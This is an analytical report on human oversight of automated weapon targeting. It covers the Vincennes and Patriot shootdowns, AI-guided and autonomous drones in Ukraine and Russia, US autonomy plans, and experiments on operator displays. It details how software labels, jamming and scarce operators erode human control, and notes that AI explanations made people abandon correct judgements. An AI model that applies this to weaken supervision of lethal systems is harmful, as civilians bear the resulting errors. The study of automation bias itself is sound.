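On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airfield served both civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The most detailed public account is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and the report includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

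The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of a possible Iranian operation around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. An Iranian patrol aircraft was flying where it could have guided an attacker to the ship. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes after the scheduled time of any commercial flight, was headed towards the Vincennes, and did not answer repeated radio warnings. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots made the ship heel sharply.

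Aegis, the ship's combat system, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their position, speed and altitude, but it did not identify aircraft types. For that, the crew relied partly on "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which a ship sends a radio signal and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. One operator saw a reply in Mode II, which the crew had been told Iranian F-14s were using, and announced that the contact was an F-14. An officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the combat information centre disputed the label.

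The airliner was not sending a Mode II code. The operator had set the IFF equipment to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and this setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. The equipment may have picked up a reply from a different aircraft near the airfield. If so, a real signal was attributed to the wrong aircraft, a kind of error that fusion software can also make.

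The captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitude figures until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the crew member responsible for tactical information reported that it was descending, and repeated this as it came closer. Three others supported him, though investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The recorded data showed no descent, and the airliner was above 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. The crew also thought it was flying at a fighter's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

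Crew members misreported the computer's altitude data, but nobody aboard seems to have deliberately overruled it based on their own judgement. The display may have made the mistake easier to make, since Crowe recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" beside an aircraft on the large screen. During a gun battle, a crew member can more easily get the direction wrong when comparing two altitude figures than when reading a single word.

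Rogers had only 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*, a Pentagon spokesman said that another US warship, the Sides, and the control tower in Dubai had reported that the airliner was not descending. Those reports could have exposed the mistake, but only if someone had relayed them to Rogers within half a minute.

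It is less certain that a correct report would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely that altitude alone would have been decisive. An aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship, and without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated it as "unidentified assumed hostile". But he accepted that a climb or descent could be a significant indicator, and that the false report might have confirmed a decision Rogers was already forming. A steady climb would also have been one of the few signs Rogers had that the aircraft was an airliner. The evidence strongly supports the finding that the crew misreported accurate data, but gives much weaker support to the popular conclusion that this one error caused the deaths.

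Rogers had the authority to stop the attack, and his senior officers could have questioned the reports he was getting. Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports in future, particularly those that changed the assessment just before firing. But he concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given what he believed, and placed the main responsibility on Iran for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner fly into it. The Navy disciplined no one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

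### The Patriot batteries: the software was wrong and the crews went along

The Patriot system combines a radar, computers and missile launchers. In Iraq in 2003, its task was to shoot down ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the pattern that a Patriot battery's software used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. A symbol on the battery's screen indicated that such a missile was coming straight at the Patriot crew. They checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply and got none. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen in the Tornado.

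The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. A second type of IFF code, which all coalition aircraft used, might have identified the aircraft, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

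The crew therefore had a wrong label and few means of checking it. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may be killed, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's faulty IFF and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British list of causes is more useful for understanding supervision, because the IFF fault helps explain why the software mislabelled the aircraft but not why the crew had so little chance of noticing the error.

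The second shootdown came on 2 April. Two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, flying back to their ship. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which draws on Central Command's summary, one battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile's. Seconds later a second battery detected the same jet, made the same mistake and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the other units more confident. The command centre ordered two missiles launched, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

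More people were able to stop the attack in this case than in the first, and they had communications. But both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so the second battery's report was not an independent opinion. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

Hawley (2007), drawing on his work for the Army Research Laboratory, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had already shown the Army that the software could misclassify aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the findings did not reach operators' training or procedures. Many users still believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

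Major General Michael Vane, who then commanded the Army's air-defence centre, thought the crews lacked vigilance and had an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley calls this automation bias but warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had taught them. Training had stressed routine drills over judgement. The Army also said in a briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills controllers needed to track other aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

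Because real targets were rare, even a few mistakes made up a large share of Patriot engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 flights. But US batteries made only 11 engagements in all, so 2 in 11, or 18 per cent, were attacks on their own side.

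The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they protected and almost certainly hit at least eight. None of the nine caused damage or loss of life. Operators were meant to act quickly and trust the software in order to stop such missiles, but doing so contributed to the deaths of three airmen. In a war with heavy missile attacks and few friendly aircraft, the same approach might have prevented more deaths than it caused.

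It is hard to say whether Patriot's operators were in the loop or on it. According to the British and American accounts, people launched the missile at the Tornado and ordered the launches at the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board nevertheless described the operating protocol as "largely automatic", and in extracts that Hawley quotes, it recommended moving towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy. Its members evidently thought that a person who orders fire based on a classification they cannot check has too little control to count as being in the loop. Hawley and his colleagues wanted soldiers to be the ultimate decision-makers in practice, and said that soldiers who accept the system's recommendations uncritically do not meet that standard.

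### The school in Minab

The United States has published no official finding that AI or sensor interpretation played a part in the strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran. But officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg said that an unreleased Pentagon investigation blamed overreliance on AI, among other causes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

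### Who was wrong, and who could have known

The three cases contain four attacks, because the two Patriot shootdowns differed in what the crews knew and whom they could ask.

| Attack | What the decision-makers had | The misreading | Time to decide | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan convoy | A drone crew's reports of live video | People took civilians for insurgents | Several hours | Up to 23 |
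| Iran Air 655 | Radar data, IFF replies and the crew's spoken reports | People took an airliner for a fighter and a climb for a descent | Under 5 minutes | 290 |
| Tornado | A symbol for an anti-radiation missile and no IFF reply | Software took an aircraft for a missile, and the crew accepted it | About 1 minute | 2 |
| F/A-18 | Matching reports from two batteries | The batteries and their command centre took an aircraft for a missile | Not in the public summary | 1 |

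People authorised all four attacks. Human approval did not prevent the attacks because each person thought they were targeting a group of insurgents, a fighter or a missile that was not there.

More time does not guarantee a correct reading either. The commander in Uruzgan had hours, far longer than a Patriot crew, and still ordered the attack. More time would probably have saved the Tornado, because new data would have changed the label on the screen without anyone having to question it. In Uruzgan, new data could help only if people accepted it, and they were already discounting whatever did not fit.

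In 1988, more trust in the Aegis computer's altitude data would have corrected the Vincennes crew's report of a descent, whereas in 2003, more doubt about the Patriot computer's label might have saved the Tornado. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would therefore not have worked in both cases. Aegis supplied a measurement of altitude, while Patriot supplied an interpretation, "anti-radiation missile", based on measurements that seem to have been accurate. The Tornado was descending in a way that met the software's criteria.

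Believing measurements and questioning labels is a better rule for operators than general trust or distrust, but a correct IFF measurement can still mislead them. The Patriot equipment correctly registered that the Tornado sent no reply, and the Vincennes probably received a real Mode II signal, yet both crews drew the wrong conclusion. A friendly aircraft can have a broken transponder, and a signal can come from a different aircraft, so an operator has to know what else could have produced the same reading.

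Agreement among several people also gave false reassurance. Suppose two observers each misidentify one aircraft in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misidentify the same aircraft only once in a hundred times. If the second adopts the first one's reading, both will be wrong once in ten times, and more confident than either would have been alone. On the Vincennes, four people agreed that the aircraft was descending, and over Karbala two batteries and a command centre agreed that they were tracking a missile. Their agreement did not show how many of them had checked for themselves.

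The remedies differed with the source of the error. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board asked for more operator involvement, along with new displays and training. More human involvement alone would have done little for Flight 655, because people were already making the decisions and the crew misreported what its own display showed. Crowe proposed a screen that showed an aircraft's direction of flight more clearly, and a second officer to check the report before the captain acted on it.

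## How are today's drones supervised?

Supervision of today's armed drones ranges from crews who watch live video and order every attack to soldiers who choose an area before launch and then have no contact with the weapon. In the war in Ukraine, most drones still attack only targets that a person has picked. Software mainly marks objects on the operator's screen and steers the drone through its last few hundred metres. Much of the public information about these weapons comes from companies that sell them or governments at war, which have little reason to publish failures.

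| Arrangement | Who interprets the sensor data? | Who selects the target? | What does the operator see? | What happens if the link fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted aircraft | The crew and analysts, sometimes with software | People | Live video throughout | No new attack |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The operator, often with software; then software alone on the final approach | The operator | Live video while the link lasts | An attack the operator has already ordered continues |
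| Group supervised by one person | Mostly software | Software proposes, and the person approves or can veto | Alerts, tracks and symbols, perhaps with images | Depends on the settings |
| Weapon that searches without a link | Software | Software, within limits people set before launch | Nothing after launch | There is no link to lose |

### Remotely piloted aircraft

People make nearly every choice that leads to an attack by a Reaper. The sensor operator points the camera, the crew and distant analysts interpret the video, and the aircraft releases a weapon only on the crew's command. If the satellite link fails, the Reaper cannot start an attack by itself. It flies a route that the crew loaded beforehand until the link returns.

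Software can still take part in the interpretation without any change to the aircraft, for example if Maven draws boxes on the video.

The small first-person-view (FPV) drones used in huge numbers in Ukraine are remotely piloted too. The pilot sees through the drone's camera and flies it into the target. Without guidance software, an FPV drone that loses its link usually misses or crashes. Losing the link is especially likely close to the target, because jammers often protect valuable targets and because hills or buildings can block the signal to a low-flying drone. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian autonomous weapons, mentions both jamming and blocked signals as reasons for adding software that holds a drone on course to a target its operator has chosen.

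### Drones that finish the attack themselves

One such drone is the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. Its software takes control for the last 500 metres of the flight, and dozens of Ukrainian units use it, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). At 100 km/h, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds.

In the simplest version of this arrangement, the operator finds and selects the target on live video, and the software only has to keep following it. *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes a case from November 2025 in which a Ukrainian FPV drone struck a Russian tank after its link had failed. A person had selected the tank, and the drone flew the last eighteen seconds alone. The operator was therefore in the loop for the choice of target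 but could not have responded to anything that happened afterwards, for example if a civilian car had pulled up beside the tank.

Other software begins interpreting the scene before the operator has chosen a target. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* relays a manufacturer's account of a module that detects and recognises objects, draws a rectangle around each and tracks them. Once the operator confirms the attack, the drone homes in on the target even if it loses the link. A product manager at TAF Industries, which makes the drone, says the module highlights targets the pilot "might otherwise miss" and reduces the pilot's mental effort by recognising different classes of vehicle. The company also says two Ukrainian brigades have tested it successfully in combat.

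The headline summary of Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda report, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes a more enthusiastic description: you may not even see the target, but the AI sees it from a kilometre away and puts a little square on it.

Suppose the drone's camera has a view 90 degrees wide and 1,280 pixels across. From a kilometre away, each pixel covers about 1.6 metres, so a lorry 2.5 metres high is fewer than two pixels tall. Johnson's average for recognition was 4 line pairs, or about 8 pixels, so the pilot could tell that it was a lorry only within about 200 metres, some seven seconds before impact at 100 km/h. The software may have a sharper image than the radio link delivers to the pilot, and crews often have a second drone watching the area that may already have shown them the lorry. Without that second view, a pilot who confirms the attack from a kilometre away is approving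 a target that the software has marked but the pilot cannot recognise.

Both versions have a human in the loop, but a pilot who confirms a rectangle drawn by the software may depend on that software to know that anything is there.

The danger of a wrong lock depends on what else is in view. Ukraine also uses interceptor drones against Russia's Shahed attack drones. After the operator locks on to a Shahed, the interceptor flies to it by itself, which helps it cope with bad weather, jamming and operator error, according to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*. Few civilian objects resemble a Shahed in the night sky over a country at war, so a wrong lock is much less likely to kill a bystander there than on a road.

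### Spiderweb

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters in an operation called Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could adjust its path after losing the pilot's signal, identify and rank targets with its own software, and detonate on impact.

The operation could therefore use two kinds of supervision on the same day. A pilot could control a drone to the end if it kept its link. If it lost the link, software could make the last choices within a group of targets a person had selected. Just Security does not report how many drones finished without a pilot, so Spiderweb is better evidence of the drones' capabilities than of how their software was used in the operation.

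Such software also has an easier task at an airfield than in many other places. The operator knows beforehand what kinds of aircraft are there, and parked aircraft don't move, so a selection remains valid for minutes after the link fails. On a road, the same software would have to handle lorries that move, turn and pass behind each other.

The American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, has had some of the same abilities with more human control. According to Just Security, earlier versions could pursue a selected target by themselves if the link failed, but operators piloted them for most of the flight and gave up control only at the final dive.

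### One person and a group of drones

Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with each other through the company's Lattice software. Anduril says such teams work under a single human operator. The operator of a large group mainly sees what the software reports.

Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security treats the interview as a report of how forces actually use the drone. If that reading is right, orders and settings keep the operator in the loop, although the drone's technology would allow less supervision.

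Jamming makes this choice of setting much more important, because a supervisor whose link is jammed can neither approve nor veto. When the link fails, a weapon with a human on the loop becomes one with the human out of the loop, unless its designers have made it hold fire in that situation. But holding fire removes much of the military benefit of a drone that can act alone, so commanders facing heavy jamming have a strong reason not to want that safeguard.

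British companies have tested a group of drones that keeps a human approval step before an attack. In a trial in Wales, eight quadcopters took off by themselves, two scouted ahead, and the others tracked targets standing in for an armoured column. An operator then gave permission to attack, and the group carried out a simulated bombing. izvestia.kiev.ua's *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*, which relays a report in The Telegraph, reports the developers' assurance that only an operator can authorise lethal force, but does not make clear whether the operator judged each vehicle or gave one permission for the whole column. Applied Intuition, one of the companies, has made more than 200 test flights but is waiting for the Ministry of Defence to decide on further funding.

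In a demonstration in California by the US start-up Scout AI, someone entered a command into the company's software, which planned the mission and passed parts of it to other software aboard a ground vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them destroyed an unarmed truck without any human intervention during the attack. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, reports that the company estimates the system needs at least another year of development.

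The company says that its software can follow rules of engagement. Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the experiments with target-identification advice, thinks the United States needs AI in defence to stay competitive, but points out that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely. One successful attack on one truck is very little evidence that they do. The company had set out the truck as the target for the test, so the demonstration could not show how often the software would choose the wrong vehicle on a busy road.

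### Weapons that search and attack without a link

Drones that choose their own targets predate the current interest in AI. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters without an operator's help. According to Just Security, it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition.

The Harpy's software interprets radio signals rather than images. It has to recognise a radar transmission, which is usually easier than telling a military lorry from a civilian one, because far fewer civilian objects emit anything similar. It cannot tell who is standing beside the transmitter, so the people who launch a Harpy have to consider that when they decide where and when to send it.

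Russia's V2U drone uses a camera to search for targets. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition when Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. According to McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms*, Ukrainian analysts also say that versions recovered in late 2025 had no equipment for outside communication. These descriptions come from one side in the war.

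The missing equipment is strong evidence that nobody could have steered or stopped those drones after launch. It is weaker evidence that software chose their targets, because a drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch doesn't need a link either. To show that software chose the targets, analysts need to know what the software was programmed to detect.

Investigators reported evidence of that kind in Zaporizhzhia, where a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays a New York Times investigation, says that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that software chose the target on the final approach. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get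 around a building and exploded before reaching them. Researchers who examined data from a recovered computer said that it listed the kinds of object the system could recognise and attack. Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined wreckage in Ukraine.

Press accounts often made the drone sound more independent than these findings suggest. The strongest label is in the title of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. The International Business Times headline, *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, goes nearly as far, although the article says operators sent the drone towards the station. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, says the Russian technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο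 μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*.

The labels differ partly because "target" can mean the petrol station, which people chose, or a tank beside it, which software chose. A supervisor with live video might have noticed people standing there, but more supervision of the last few seconds would not have corrected the earlier decision to send the drone to a place where civilians were likely to be.

### The dispute over the Kargu-2

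It can be hard to establish after an attack how a drone was supervised, as with the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council discussed its possible use as an autonomous weapon by Libyan government forces against logistics convoys and retreating fighters. The drones reportedly attacked these targets without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous.

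STM disputes this, saying that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes in full. That description of the intended use doesn't prove that the forces in Libya followed it. The lack of a data connection doesn't prove that software chose the targets either, because a drone can also lack a connection while it continues towards a vehicle that an operator has already selected. Records of who selected each target, and when, could settle the question, but the wreckage alone probably could not.

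Ukraine's own claims raise similar doubts. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that selected targets without contact with a pilot, but that nobody was mass-producing it. There are also reports of autonomous Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, but McAuliffe notes that their operators reportedly programmed them in advance, so the drones may not have selected their own targets.

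The aviation commentator Kostiantyn Kryvolap goes much further in 24 Канал's *Б'ють на 2000 кілометрів*, claiming that all of Ukraine's long-range drones now carry AI. He reasons that Starlink, the satellite internet service, does not work in Russia, so pilots can hardly be steering drones there at the end of their flight. This is a reasonable argument that navigation or guidance is automated, but it doesn't show that the software chooses targets, since a planner can select a fixed target such as a refinery weeks earlier.

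### How jamming reduces supervision

In *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, Shekhovtsov attributes the rapid development of drones on both sides mainly to the jamming of radio signals between operator and drone. As jamming improves, a person can control less of the flight. Software can control the rest, so each improvement in jamming gives developers a reason to let software take over sooner.

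Once a drone can finish an attack after losing its link, the next step is to let it begin one on its own. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that Russia is moving in this direction because it lacks the communications to control drones far from its own forces. Without a satellite network or a chain of relays, it can attack distant buildings whose coordinates it knows, but not moving vehicles. A drone that searches an area by itself can attack those too. They also argue that the technology already exists, so whether an armed force takes this step depends on its willingness to do so.

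Armed forces can keep supervising their drones despite jamming. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the picture and the commands without radio. Jammers can't interrupt it, so the operator keeps the full video until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it suits short flights near the front better than searches hundreds of kilometres away.

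Soldiers also have reasons to keep an operator, including their own safety. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term, at least to guide a drone to its target area. He warns that if a drone flew 200 kilometres without an operator, an error along the way could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

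### How shortages of operators reduce it

A shortage of operators would also push armed forces toward autonomous guidance, though Ukrainian accounts usually give jamming as the reason for it. The size of the shortage depends on how many drones must fly at once. If each operator flies five expendable drones a day, 200 operators could use 300,000 drones in 300 days. But an attack with 1,000 drones in the air together, each with its own operator, requires 1,000 operators. Mass production therefore creates a shortage of operators mainly when armed forces want to fly many drones at the same time.

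Software also reduces the skill each operator needs. Someone who selects a rectangle marking a target on the screen and lets the drone fly the rest of the way does not need a pilot's practice at hitting a moving vehicle through a flickering picture. An armed force can therefore train operators faster, but they may have spent less time studying such pictures and be worse at noticing when the software labels something wrongly.

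Cheap drones also change how commanders judge errors. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN write that even if the algorithms were wrong 25 per cent of the time, the number of weapons would make up for it. That is true only for the attacker, and only if the errors are harmless misses. At that rate, 250 out of 1,000 drones would fail. The attacker could make up for misses by sending more drones, but if those 250 had attacked the wrong objects, sending more would also increase the number of wrong attacks.

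Their investigation also warns that an operator's confirmation can become a formality when software delivers many recommendations quickly.

### How many drones identify their own targets?

Nobody has published a reliable count of drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate or guide themselves, but McAuliffe reports that they seem to make up a small percentage of the millions that Russia and Ukraine have deployed. Even 1 per cent of 2 million drones would be 20,000. Fewer would be able to select and attack targets without a person, because many AI systems only navigate or follow a target that an operator has picked.

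Ukraine's official figures from September 2026 mostly count products. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) cites the defence ministry as saying that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones and that soldiers can choose from 46 AI products on Brave1 Market, the state's online marketplace for defence technology. Ukrainian forces also use more than 70 models of weapons systems that rely on AI or computer vision to hit targets. The 46 products include software that only steadies the image, and the count of models does not show how many units of each are in use.

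Ukraine's Ministry of Defense claims that hits with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports the claim without a starting figure, so it could mean a rise from 20 hits a month to 200 or from 2,000 to 20,000. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* describes the same claim as an increase in strikes. Neither version gives a hit rate, which would have halved if Ukraine had launched 20 times as many AI-guided drones to get ten times as many hits.

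The only recent figures that resemble a hit rate come from a test conducted by the ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster. Seven companies entered drones with automatic guidance. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the vehicle at least twice in three attempts. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

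A drone could meet this pass mark without hitting its target reliably. One that hit on half of all attempts would have an even chance of passing, and one that hit on three attempts in four would pass about 84 per cent of the time, close to the observed pass rate of six in seven. But with so few companies and attempts, the true hit rate could easily be much higher or lower. The test also measured whether the drone struck a particular vehicle, and the published conditions mention no decoys or civilian cars. Good results would show that the guidance works, but would show little about how often the software would pick the wrong object in a village.

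The ministry says that a person still decides whether to use AI guidance against the enemy, and RBC-Ukraine adds that soldiers will make that decision for each mission. A unit with a drone that can lock on to targets by itself may therefore use that function every day or seldom, and counts of equipment don't show how often. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has nevertheless warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, according to NPR.

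### American plans

The United States intends to buy far more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the armed forces to introduce hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems during 2026 and has spoken of millions in later years, according to *Projekat "Azenkur"* in the Serbian tabloid Kurir. Kurir notes that these systems will not necessarily all choose their own targets.

*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a Pentagon office to oversee unmanned systems. On 30 September he put that office in charge of Project Agincourt, a plan to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems and prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The command is still only a concept, according to the National Law Review. The president can establish it, but the Senate would have to approve its four-star commander, and the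 budget powers Hegseth described may need legislation. A Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command with less power over procurement.

Army guidance issued on 1 October calls for a separate command for future and autonomous systems. It also calls for faster fielding, by the 2028 fiscal year, of autonomous artillery and missile systems, combat vehicles, and systems for finding targets. The list includes resupply boats and machines for breaching obstacles, so "autonomous" here covers much equipment that never needs to select a target to attack.

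The leaders of Project Agincourt promise that the Pentagon will choose which systems to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on their letter of 19 October, which gives no start date for operational testing. Testing in realistic conditions is a sensible way to choose equipment, but the result depends on what the testers count. Hits on enemy vehicles are easy to record in combat, but people have to go back and check to find the vehicles that software missed or the civilian ones it labelled as military.

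Just Security interprets the Pentagon's directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise the use of fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no reports to the contrary. The Pentagon has not directly said that it isn't deploying them.

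## Which displays, working methods and training help an operator disagree with the machine?

Operators are better able to reject a wrong label when they have something to check it against and enough time to do so. Explanations and confidence scores help less reliably, and in some experiments they made people more willing to accept the machine's mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from studies of students, online workers and civilian rescue systems, and none of the tests below involved a real attack.

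| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image beside the label | Viewing time and radio capacity | Tested on recorded missions, but not against a display without the image |
| Confidence shown | Slower decisions and more refusals of good advice | Tested, with mixed results |
| Explanation of the software's reasoning | Reading time, and sometimes overload | Tested, with mixed results |
| Second sensor or observer | Another person or aircraft, and delay | In use among firefighters; tested in simulated teams |
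| Judgement before the label appears | Several seconds per alert | Related experiments |
| Planted errors | Some attention, and a risk of real harm | A proposal here, borrowed from airport screening |
| Fewer drones per operator | More operators | Indirect |
| Less autonomy in unfamiliar conditions | More work for the operator, often in bad weather | Mostly design proposals |
| Training | Training time | One comparison of cadets with the public |

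### The image beside the label

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) describes an experiment with a robot that searched buildings for gunmen and recommended what armour to wear. The simplest of three displays showed only the robot's finding and recommendation. The second added a bar showing the level of danger, and the third also had seven thermal images from inside the building, in which participants could look for the gunman.

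People can see the image and still miss the machine's mistake. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied the display of DroneResponse, the rescue system in which one person supervises several small drones. In an initial design exercise, 26 students watched recordings of simulated missions and described what they thought was happening. In one recording, a drone mistook a ball for a person and started following it. When several events happened at once, 83 per cent could not understand or check all of them.

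One student complained that the relevant information was scattered across the screen, so the researchers put the video frames that led to a drone's decision next to the explanation for it. They also moved a short description of each event, and of how the drone responded, to the drone's symbol on the map.

Seventy-eight online workers then each watched one of five recorded missions, which lasted about 90 seconds each. Seven experts, with one to five years' experience of drones, watched all five. In one mission, a drone reported a person who was not there and began tracking, and five of the seven experts believed the report.

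About 81 per cent of the online workers who saw that mission examined the video or mentioned wanting to, but they also made ten comments about how hard it was to recognise objects in it. Many of their checks probably failed because the picture was hard to read, and a clearer image or a closer view would have helped more than a reminder to be careful.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

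In two of the missions, one drone correctly reported a person while another reported mist that did not exist. With brief explanations, 64 per cent of the online workers understood what both drones were doing. With detailed explanations, only 48 per cent did, and a quarter noticed that a drone had switched from searching to tracking. Only about 20 per cent looked at both drones' video.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that a display for several drones should show only what the operator needs for an immediate decision. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Each mission had about 16 online viewers on average, so the difference between 64 and 48 per cent is only two or three people. The brief version did not feel easier either, with a median workload score of 86 against 84.5 for the detailed one.

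They also concluded that explanations made automation bias worse, but the study couldn't show this because it had no display without explanations for comparison.

The display saved the operator's attention by giving a detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence was below a threshold. The operator therefore had the least to check when the drone was confident but wrong, as with the imaginary mist in the brief version.

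A more recent experiment did include a group without explanations. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people who knew something about AI to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 and wrong about 6. One group saw only the software's verdicts, a second had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence as the dashboard.

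| Result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Keeping a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved decisions overall, probably by persuading people to accept correct verdicts they would otherwise have rejected, but they also led people to abandon correct judgements of their own. Accepting every alert without reading anything would have scored 70 per cent, so the chatbot group gained almost nothing from its conversations. Yet it rated its explanations slightly higher than the dashboard group rated theirs. Operators' opinions of a display are therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them catch errors.

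The results were better in Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. They had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, using software advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, the display showed how the software had reached its advice, including which conditions along the route it had taken into account. In those missions, the students judged the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work less demanding.

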